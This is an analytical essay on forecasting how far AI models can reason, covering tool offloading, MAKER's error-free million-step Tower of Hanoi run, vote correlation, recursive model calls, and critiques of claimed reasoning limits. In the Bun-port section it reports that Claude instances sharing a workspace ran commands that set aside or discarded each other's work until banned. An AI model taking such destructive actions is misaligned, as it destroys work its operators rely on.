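The limit disappears if the model can read from and write to external memory any number of times. Malach and colleagues prove that, with suitable training examples, a simple learning method can then handle any computable task of this kind at any size. The model performs one small step at a time while the memory holds the rest.

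In their experiments, the state-space model Mamba trained on logic circuits with up to 10 nodes and then solved 1,000-node circuits 98% of the time. After training on additions of up to five digits, it added 1,000-digit numbers without error. On the Tower of Hanoi, it trained on up to eight disks and solved 12-disk puzzles only 49% of the time in the best of ten training runs.

These models learned from worked examples of the right procedure, so the experiments don't show that a general-purpose model would find it on its own. Transformers given the same training did far worse on the longer problems in most of these tests. The tools only stored or retrieved information, and the model carried out every logical step, so execution length can grow a hundredfold without a solver doing the deduction.

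### Work that a program can take over

A program can take over a piece of work if someone can state it completely and a known method solves it in reasonable time. Many jobs contain some parts that fit this description and others that don't:

| Job | What a program can do | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Granting access under a policy | Apply the rules | Whether training from five years ago still counts |
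| Scheduling staff | Find a timetable that meets every constraint | Which constraints people would be willing to relax |
| Fixing software | Run the tests | What the software should do in cases no test covers |
| Proving a theorem | Check each step | Whether the formal statement means what was intended |
| Planning research | Run simulations and statistics | Which question is worth asking, and when to give up |

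The right-hand column contains judgement, open-ended planning and unclear specifications. A solver can't help with these until someone has turned them into definite rules, which may be most of the job. If the policy leaves unclear whether Alice's training has expired, the model has to choose a reading to translate it into Prolog, and the interpreter will apply that reading whether or not it is correct.

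Holmes and Schmitt give a hypothetical example of a task that combines thinking and coding. A person thinks about the problem for 30 minutes and writes the code in two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and writes the code in 15. The model finishes in one hour instead of two and a half, although it thinks more slowly. A task horizon measured in human hours would credit it with all 150 minutes, most of which is programming. The same model might do much worse on a task that consisted of 150 minutes of thinking.

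### Whether within-context depth still matters

One view, represented by Lawsen, is that the reported collapse on long puzzles reflects how much text a model can or will write, and that a model has understood the problem if it can write the right program. On this view, a model's mistakes in writing out all the steps hardly matter if a program can carry them out.

*The Illusion of Thinking* takes the opposite view. It found that giving models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't improve their results. Critics suggested that this was because the models already knew the procedure by heart, so the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle that needs fewer moves. They report the same weakness there and conclude that reasoning models have general difficulty carrying out logical steps.

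Both can be right, because the puzzle experiments test execution by hand and Lawsen's test avoids it. The disagreement matters for work whose steps stay in ordinary language, such as finding out why two contract clauses conflict or why an experiment gave a strange result. Within-context depth still matters for that work, and it also matters when a model checks its own translation. Errors in a translation often show up only when the model works out what several rules imply together.

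For a forecast, the effect of offloading depends on what share of failures it can prevent. Suppose a fraction q of an agent's fatal errors are slips in deductions that a program could do. If offloading removes all of them and adds no translation errors, the remaining error rate is 1 − q times the old one. Under a constant hazard, the task horizon grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − q)

If q is 50%, the horizon doubles, which is equal to about 131 days of progress at METR's rate since 2023. If q is 90%, the horizon grows tenfold, equal to about 14 months of progress. After that, better solvers don't lengthen it further, and it grows only as fast as the model improves at everything else.

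Forecasters should treat offloading work to programs as a one-time increase in the level of the trend, unless the share of work that programs can do is growing. They should add this increase only to forecasts that start from tests without tools. The agents METR tests can already run code, so their task horizons include much of the benefit, and adding the increase would count that part twice.

Someone could measure the size of the increase by writing ProLong's problems in English, giving each model a Prolog interpreter, and recording how many translations were right, how many programs finished and how many results the model reported correctly. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether the length of specification they can translate reliably is growing as fast as the depth they can reason to without tools.

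## Adjusting for external memory, task decomposition and voting

Decomposition also works on ordinary text, whereas offloading needs a formal statement of the problem. Each model call needs only a few steps of reasoning, and conventional software stores the results. The whole task can take far more steps than any single call could manage, provided that someone can divide it into suitable pieces and that errors in them don't accumulate.

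### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea in its most extreme form with a system called MAKER. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Leading models given the whole puzzle at once solve it reliably only up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

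Each MAKER call made one move. Its prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The call returned a move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call. The prompt left out all earlier moves, so the millionth prompt was about as long as the first. In trials on single steps, the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

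For every step, the program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and asked again. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short replies but about 1 in 10 for those beyond roughly 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model considered what was underneath the smallest disk, found three legal moves where the procedure should have left one, and kept reconsidering until it ran out of tokens. The program also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, a check that someone had to write for this particular puzzle.

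Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could print the same moves, and say they wanted to test whether execution by language models can scale. The result also comes from a single run, and one success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system succeeds at least 5% of the time. The individual steps are better evidence, because nearly all were settled within the first few votes.

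### Why a lead of three or four votes is enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the first is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The chance that voting picks the right answer is therefore

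1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and a task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s.

With p = 0.99, the ratio (1 − p)/p is about 0.0101. A lead of 3 gives a per-step error rate of about 1.03 in a million. Over 1,048,575 steps, that is 1.08 expected errors, so the chance of a perfect run is e^(−1.08), or 34%. A lead of 4 cuts the error rate to about 1 in 100 million and raises the chance to 99%.

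The next table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and the average number of usable replies per step, which is roughly k/(2p − 1):

| Accuracy per reply | Lead needed | Replies per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

A model that gets one step in ten wrong therefore needs only about three times as many replies as one that gets one step in a thousand wrong. If the less accurate model costs a tenth as much per reply, it is the better choice. This is why Meyerson and colleagues could use a cheap model, and why progress in the best models matters less for this kind of work.

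The required vote lead rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of replies, and with it the cost, grows as s × ln(s). At 99% accuracy, going from a million steps to a billion raises the lead from 4 to 6 and the cost 1,500-fold. Time is a harder limit, because votes can run in parallel but dependent steps can't. If each call took five seconds, the million moves would take 61 days.

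Giving each call more steps quickly increases the compute needed, because two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and long replies rarely do. If each step is correct with probability p, using m steps per call instead of one multiplies the compute by about 1/p^(m − 1). This ignores a small saving from needing fewer votes. At 99% accuracy per step, the factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and around 23,000 for 1,000.

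All of this rests on four conditions, which few real jobs meet as well as the Tower of Hanoi does:

- Someone has already divided the task into steps. Here the researchers supplied the procedure.
- Everything the next call needs fits in a short description. Here it is the position of 20 disks and the last move.
- At every step, the right answer is likelier than any wrong one.
- One call's error doesn't make another call's error on the same step more likely.

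### When the favourite is wrong

If a wrong answer is the most likely one at some step, voting makes an error there more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer at one step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the winner needs a lead of 4 votes, the right answer wins only 16% of the time, and with a lead of 10 it wins less than 2% of the time. With a lead of 4, a single step like this would cut the chance of a perfect million-move run from 99% to 16%.

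Long tasks give such steps many chances to occur. If the wrong favourite always wins, a perfect run requires that there be none at all:

| Share of steps with a wrong favourite | Expected number in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.003% |

A test of average accuracy won't reveal shares this small. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. This was encouraging but still compatible with as many as 3 hopeless steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the full puzzle.

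In the full run, step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies then listed the new position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. They have no explanation for why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

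Discarding suspicious replies seems to have helped mainly by removing shared errors. When the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would produce. Discarding those replies removed some of these double errors.

On questions of judgement, shared errors are much more common. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether a claim had support, a mathematical solution was correct, a program worked or an answer was true. They estimated the correlation between voters' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the voters are effectively copies. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three barely helped.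 For openly available models from different families, the average was still about 0.6.

With correlation ρ, their formula for the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ρ = 0.6, voters who are each right 80% of the time can reduce their error rate from 20% to about 14%, and no number of extra voters will bring it lower. Voters who are right 99% of the time get down to 0.13%, which would still leave about 1,400 wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle.

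The two studies are compatible if they measured different kinds of error. GPT-4.1-mini can move a disk correctly but occasionally slips, and a fresh sample is unlikely to slip at the same step. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in every sample. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* calls the resulting agreement "confabulation consensus" and attributes it partly to shared training data. Voting corrects slips well but misconceptions poorly, so a forecaster has to know which of them causes most failures in the tasks being forecast.

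Even a rare shared failure can cause most of a majority vote's errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who usually err independently but occasionally enter a shared state with a different error rate. Suppose each voter is wrong 10% of the time normally and 90% of the time in the shared state. Without the shared state, the majority is wrong in about 0.09% of cases. If the shared state occurs in 1% of cases, the majority is wrong in 1.1%, and more than 90% of those errors occur in the shared state.

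### Carrying the state forward

MAKER's memory is a list of 20 numbers, but an agent in the middle of an office task has much more to remember. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) includes a template for the summary that such an agent should write before its context fills up. The summary should cover the goal, what is done, what failed and the exact error, the names and identifiers of everything involved, whether logins are still valid, how far the agent has got through a list of results, and the single next action. If a summary omits any of these, the next call may repeat finished work or continue from the wrong place.

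Compaction replaces a long history with a summary. Another method is a notes file that the agent updates as it goes. One version in *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, gives the model the whole file every time but cuts it to 200 lines after each update. A third method, in *Context as an Environment* (2026), keeps the full history outside the context and has the agent write code to search it. Nothing is lost, but the agent has to identify when it needs to search.

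These methods also make it easier to confuse a long task with a long context. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can work through a long task with a short context by summarising aggressively, at some risk of error, and that a model with a huge context may retain nothing between sessions.

Adding text to a prompt to help with one part of a task can make the model worse at another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger task of 400 easy steps. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy a code, say whether the code had appeared before, and write a running count of records. Without added text, the count was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. With a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were about as accurate as before.

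A memory block that listed the codes already seen cut errors in spotting repeats by about three-quarters, but it also made the count wrong in all 20 runs. A developer who measured only the repeat errors would have considered the block a success.

Once wrong, the count tended to stay wrong because the model continued from its own last answer. When Serval planted a count that was 10 too high, all 20 runs carried the error forward. A reminder of the true count before each record corrected it within two steps. In a harder test over 200 steps, with irrelevant text before every record, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when each record came with the reminder, and in 19 when each came with neutral text of the same length instead. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of 15 runs that got one, five never recovered and five recovered but went wrong again.

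This supports MAKER's design, in which every call gets the full state. But Serval's reminder came from a program that always had the right count. An agent writes its own notes, and a wrong entry repeated at every step could hurt as much as a correct one helps. The experiment also used a small model without written reasoning, and models that reason before answering may be less fragile.

### Models that call themselves

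A model can also decide for itself how to split a task. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formalises a design in which the model opens a fresh context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. The model can open further contexts while solving the subproblem, but it reads only the innermost one at any moment, so the working text stays short however long the whole computation becomes.

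Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply this to long inputs. They store the input as a variable in a Python session, and the model writes code that cuts it up and calls a model on the pieces. These are GPT-5's scores out of 100, with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, handling the pieces in the one-level version:

| Task | Whole input in context | Compaction | Recursive calls, one level | Up to three levels |
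|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Totals that depend on nearly every line | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Lists that depend on nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Compaction did reasonably well when the answer depended on a few documents but failed completely when it depended on every pair of lines, because a summary can't keep every line. The comparison is a little unfair to compaction, since the researchers used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries. On the research questions, most of the gain came from keeping the documents outside the context. A version with no recursive calls scored 88.0, and an ordinary coding agent that read the documents from a file scored 94.0. Recursion made the clearest difference on the task that depended on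 every pair of lines.

More levels can also lower scores. With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, the score on totals fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Qwen3-Coder made many syntax errors, and each extra level required it to write more code, which created more chances for error. Average costs were similar to those of other methods, but a few runs where the model had trouble finding an answer cost far more than the rest.

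Their results on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems built from dependent subproblems, say the most about who finds the decomposition. They tested GPT-5.2 alone, with recursive calls, and with recursive calls plus hints on how to split each kind of problem:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive calls | Recursive calls and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
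| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, letting the model split problems up made it perform much worse until it was told how to split them. Performance improved in logic and chess, but part of the gain may come from offloading work to Python, which the recursive version could run and the plain model apparently couldn't.

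Models can learn to decompose tasks better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded examples of recursive work from other tasks, and its scores on the four long-input tasks rose by a median of 28%. Meyerson and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini find its own decomposition of multiplication problems by repeatedly splitting them in two and voting on each split. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is an early sign at most, because there is already a well-known way to split multiplication problems.

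### Porting Bun in 11 days

The largest practical example is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude took 11 days in May 2026, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral source.

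He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. A second file recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, dozens of Claude instances translated all 1,448, one file at a time. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers, who saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, caught several bugs in code that compiled cleanly.

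Within two minutes, instances sharing a workspace were running commands that set aside or discarded one another's work, and Sumner had to ban those commands. He supervised the work for most of the 11 days, monitoring the process and having Claude revise the instructions when something went wrong.

When the first full translation was finished, none of it worked. Claude then fixed the compiler errors, got individual commands running and worked through Bun's test suite. Few projects have a comparable suite. It makes about a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes.

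The tests turned the vague goal of "the same program in Rust" into failures that Claude could fix one at a time. If each translated file had a 98% chance of being right, about 29 of the 1,448 would be wrong, and without tests someone would have to find them by reading the code. The reviewing instances alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their own reasoning by checking it without outside information, which the compiler and tests supplied here. Nobody repeated the port without the tests, so we don't know how much they helped.

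They can't guarantee that the port is correct, either. The same suite and a memory-error detector ran on every change to the Zig version, and memory bugs still reached users. Sumner switched languages because of those bugs. The best evidence that the port works is that people use it. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since a release of 17 June, and Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

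Recording the port as a task horizon of several thousand hours would be a mistake. If the small team had three people working 1,800 hours each, the average file would represent under four hours of work, which is within the task horizons METR had already measured. The translation was also mostly parallel work, which METR's measure excludes. The debugging afterwards is more impressive because its steps depended more on one another, but its length can't be estimated from Sumner's account.

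### What to forecast instead of depth

Within-context depth hardly matters for tasks that meet MAKER's conditions. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no step has a wrong answer that is more likely than the right one. For a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, accepting an answer only once it leads by 4 votes then raises the task length it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 67 million.

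Steps where the system's most common answer is wrong then limit how long a task it can complete. If they make up a share w of all steps and the wrong answer always wins the vote, the length reachable at 50% success can't exceed about ln(2)/w, however many votes the system collects. This is the formula for independent errors with w in place of the error rate. If w is 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 6,900 steps. A forecaster interested in this kind of system should therefore track w across model generations, by running each of many different steps repeatedly and counting those where a wrong answer leads. Confirming that w is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps without a single case. None of the studies above reports w across model generations.

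How easily a task can be split up depends largely on how much each piece depends on information from the others. Applying an access policy is easy to split, since each call can apply one rule and add its conclusion to a list of established facts. Translating a program is also easy to split by file, once a guide sets the shared conventions. Finding out why an experiment failed is much harder to split, because nobody knows in advance which details matter, so a summary may leave out an important one.

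Planning how to divide a task can itself require deep reasoning. Repeatedly splitting a task in two produces about a million pieces after 20 levels, so the plan for a huge task can be quite shallow if the planner can choose each split by looking only at the piece being split. But if it has to work out how a split will affect pieces many steps later, it needs the long chain of reasoning that decomposition was supposed to avoid. A bad split near the top also spoils everything below it, and repeated votes may all favour the same bad split. GPT-5.2's results in mathematics suggest that planning was still a weakness when the model wasn't given a plan.

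I would therefore keep two forecasts.

One forecast covers work that someone has already divided into small pieces with a way to check them. It should estimate cost, waiting time and how often the most common answer is wrong. The other forecast covers everything else and should follow measured task horizons. External memory, like offloading, needs little separate adjustment in this second forecast, because METR's agents can already keep notes in files. Work should move from the second forecast to the first only when models have shown that they can divide it up themselves on tasks without hints.

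## Checking the forecast against earlier predicted limits

Since 2023, researchers have published several claims that language models can't reason beyond some depth or complexity. Enough time has passed to check most of these predicted limits. Some failed within months, and others still hold but apply more narrowly than many readers assumed.

### LeCun's compounding errors

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun. A language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token at a time and bases each on those before it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. A slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the probability that an n-token answer is correct as (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors". In posts reprinted on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun adds that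 training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that aren't autoregressive.

This is the simple model of independent errors again, with tokens as the steps. The reachable length grows as e falls, so the model doesn't imply a maximum length. To conclude that these models are doomed, LeCun also needs to show that training can't reduce e enough for useful work, which doesn't follow from the formula.

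He also needs errors to be permanent. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability c at each step. If aₙ is its chance of being on track after n steps, then

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ(1 − e) + (1 − aₙ)c

and this settles at c/(c + e). With e at 1% and c at 10%, the model is on track about 91% of the time, however long it runs. With c at zero, the chance falls to zero, as LeCun predicted. Recovery helps when only the final result counts, as in a calculation where the model can cross out a wrong line. It doesn't help if the error was a payment to the wrong account.

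*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that check their own output. The evidence since 2023 mostly goes against LeCun. DeepSeek-R1 writes far more tokens than DeepSeek-V3 before it answers, yet it could add more than 100 numbers, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. If every extra token carried the same risk of an unrecoverable error, the longer output should have made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate. MAKER's million correct moves show that a system can also control errors from outside the model.

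LeCun still sees language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). He now also argues, in a debate that The Decoder describes, that they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. Rejecting the compounding argument does not answer this objection.

### Multiplication and composition

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. They concluded that transformers solve such tasks by matching pieces of computations seen in training, without developing systematic problem-solving skills. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but almost never succeeded with two four-digit numbers. After extensive training on multiplication, GPT-3 did well on problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones.

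They also gave a theoretical argument using the recursion above. If a model rarely returns to a correct value by chance, c is much smaller than e, and the probability of a wrong answer approaches one as the number of steps grows. Lawsen calls this kind of argument "statistical inevitability" and objects to its assumption that models can't recognise and adapt to their own limitations.

A different training method later overcame the multiplication failure. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, with written steps and then gradually removed them. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, though it couldn't get past four digits with ordinary training. The failure at four digits therefore reflected how developers had trained the models, not a limit of transformers in general. A model that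 can write out its working or use a calculator should be even less likely to fail.

The finding about larger problems has held up better. Deng and colleagues trained their model on nine-digit examples, so it didn't have to solve larger problems than it had seen. In the experiments by Malach and colleagues described earlier, transformers that had learned from short examples did badly on much longer ones. Forecasters should expect a model's depth on a puzzle to depend partly on the depths in its training data.

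### What one pass through a transformer can compute

A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can do only a fixed number of rounds of computation, however long the input is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) formalizes this limit by proving that circuits with a fixed number of layers can do anything such a transformer can do in one pass, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. These circuits use threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on.

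Most theorists believe that circuits of this kind can't follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five objects and report the final order, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer fails at this in a single pass once the series is long enough.

The theorem doesn't establish where a particular model fails. A model could combine the swaps in pairs, as with the running sum, and cover a million swaps in twenty rounds. Current models have enough layers that this may be possible in principle. In practice, the models that Sinha and colleagues tested couldn't multiply even two small matrices without written reasoning, so what they had learned limited them well before the theoretical bound did.

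Merrill and Sabharwal's next paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), showed how written steps lift the limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the text. The model gains very little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the swaps. If it can grow as any power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently, usually defined as in polynomial time. The last two results need a small change to the standard architecture.

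These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model using them will avoid mistakes over thousands of steps. The theory therefore explains why written reasoning made such a large difference to depth, but it can't predict the growth of reliable depth.

The one-pass limit still holds, and models still seem shallow in that setting, judging by their results on Redwood Research's questions about linked facts.

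### ZebraLogic

*ZebraLogic* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, uses puzzles in which a solver must work out who lives in each house and what they drink, drive or keep as a pet. With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible arrangements. That is 4 for the smallest puzzles and about 10^17 for the largest, which have six houses and six attributes. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of arrangements grew:

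| Possible arrangements | Puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 320 | 84.7% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 280 | 28.9% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 200 | 4.0% | 73.5% | 78.0% |
| Over 10 billion | 200 | 1.0% | 28.5% | 42.5% |

Lin and colleagues called this the "curse of complexity". They found it persisted with larger models and more computation per answer, and suggested it reflected inherent constraints on current models' reasoning.

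The table already gave a reason for doubt, because the reasoning models' scores did not decline until the puzzles were thousands of times larger. In July 2025, five months after the paper appeared, Qwen's developers reported an overall score of 95.0% for an updated Qwen3-235B model that answers without a separate reasoning phase, up from 37.7% for the version it replaced. If they used the same 1,000 puzzles, the new model got at most 50 wrong. Even if all 50 were among the largest puzzles, it solved at least 75% of that group, compared with o1's 42.5%.

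This is a developer's own figure, and logic puzzles are easy to generate for training. Still, an inherent limit shouldn't disappear with training. The decline may have moved beyond six houses, where this test can't detect it. On the harder puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, even the best model failed most of the time.

ZebraLogic also doesn't measure inference depth directly. A puzzle with a vast number of possible arrangements may take only a few forced deductions to solve, while a smaller one may require a lot of trial and error.

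### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple paper on puzzle solving, made the claim that attracted the most attention. It tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Where the researchers could set a limit, they allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle:

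| Puzzle | Moves needed at size N | Size where failure set in | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi (N disks) | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 8 | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping (N checkers of each colour) | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 | 24 |
| River Crossing (N pairs of people) | Roughly proportional to N | 3 | 11 |

A fourth puzzle, Blocks World, involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In all four, the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then wrote less near the point of collapse, although most had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be facing fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

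Strictly, the results apply only to early-2025 models that had to give the whole solution in one reply, without tools. Still, the difference between puzzle sizes is hard to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but with eight disks models typically made their first error around move 40 or 50. At a constant error rate, a model that typically made an error by move 50 would complete 31 moves only about half the time. Accuracy per move must therefore have been lower with eight disks. The same model sometimes lasted over 100 moves with 10 disks but under 50 with 12.

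#### Output length, impossible puzzles and prompts

In reply, Lawsen argues that the collapse was mostly an artefact of the tests. At 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for about 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests they chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

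That doesn't explain illegal moves early in the solution. Listing the moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and abbreviation alone doesn't account for a wrong move a fifth of the way through. The output limit is a good explanation for failures beyond 12 disks, and the Apple researchers removed those sizes from a later version of the paper.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. Each pair consists of an actor and an agent, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs. The original paper tested these cases and counted them as failures. The later version leaves them out and points out that the models it tested already failed with three pairs.

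Lawsen also criticised the Blocks World prompt, which asks for the minimum number of moves although the grading accepts any valid solution. Finding the minimum is much harder. The criticism is fair, but Lawsen didn't rerun the test with different wording. His own experiment had models write a program to print the Hanoi moves, so it didn't test the step-by-step execution that the Apple researchers wanted to measure.

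#### The replication

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested these explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, each prompt asked for only a few moves, starting from the position the model had reached, so the model never had to write a long reply. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. With only 10 trials at each size, no successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, but the result is still strong evidence against output length as the main cause.

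Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They also kept using many tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve, so the drop in effort isn't an inevitable result of difficulty.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

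The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty here. With a boat for four, two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back and crosses again with the next pair. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings, but the solver needs only that one short rule. With five pairs and a boat for three, few valid solutions exist, and a small mistake can rule them all out. A forecaster who took 197 crossings to mean 197 steps of reasoning depth would badly overestimate the model.

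#### Removing the randomness

Other critics suggested that models collapsed because they choose tokens partly at random, so a longer answer is more likely to include a bad choice. The Apple researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier. With random sampling it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks, while at temperature zero it already failed at eight. In Blocks World with four blocks, it solved 44.1% of puzzles with sampling and none at temperature zero.

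This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause for DeepSeek-R1. It doesn't rule out compounding errors, because the most probable token can be wrong, and a longer solution has more places where that can happen. The low temperature may also have hurt the model's performance. DeepSeek recommends about 0.6 for R1 because lower values can cause endless repetition.

The Hanoi limit has therefore held up in the setting where the researchers measured it. In late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues, who built MAKER, reported that leading models given the whole puzzle at once were reliable only up to five or six disks. None of these studies tested 2026 models. The falling effort may be more persistent, since several of the 2026 models on ProLong wrote too little to have worked through the deepest proofs.

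### One more step every N months

*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an early-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted slow growth rather than a limit. It put DeepSeek and o3 at about four consecutive reasoning steps, a number its author admitted was a guess. In a comment, the author rejected any fixed doubling time and expected "an ability to reliably do one more step every N months".

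The author had noticed that DeepSeek kept rechecking its work, and inferred that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument. Someone else replied that the model's training gave it no reason to stop checking, so the repetition didn't show that checking was necessary. Another participant expected the length of tasks models can complete to double every four to six months, starting from about an hour in software engineering.

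The comment never gave a value for N, so only the shape of the growth can be tested. The answer depends on what counts as a step:

| Measure | Early 2025 | Later result | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof depth | 4 (the author's guess) | 16 to 20 (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | About one step a month, or a doubling every 6 to 7 months |
| Inferences in proofs of that depth | About 9 | About 1,000 | A doubling every 2 months |
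| Running-sum additions at 80% accuracy | Over 100 (DeepSeek-R1) | 2,176 (GPT-5, August 2025) | About 300 more steps a month |
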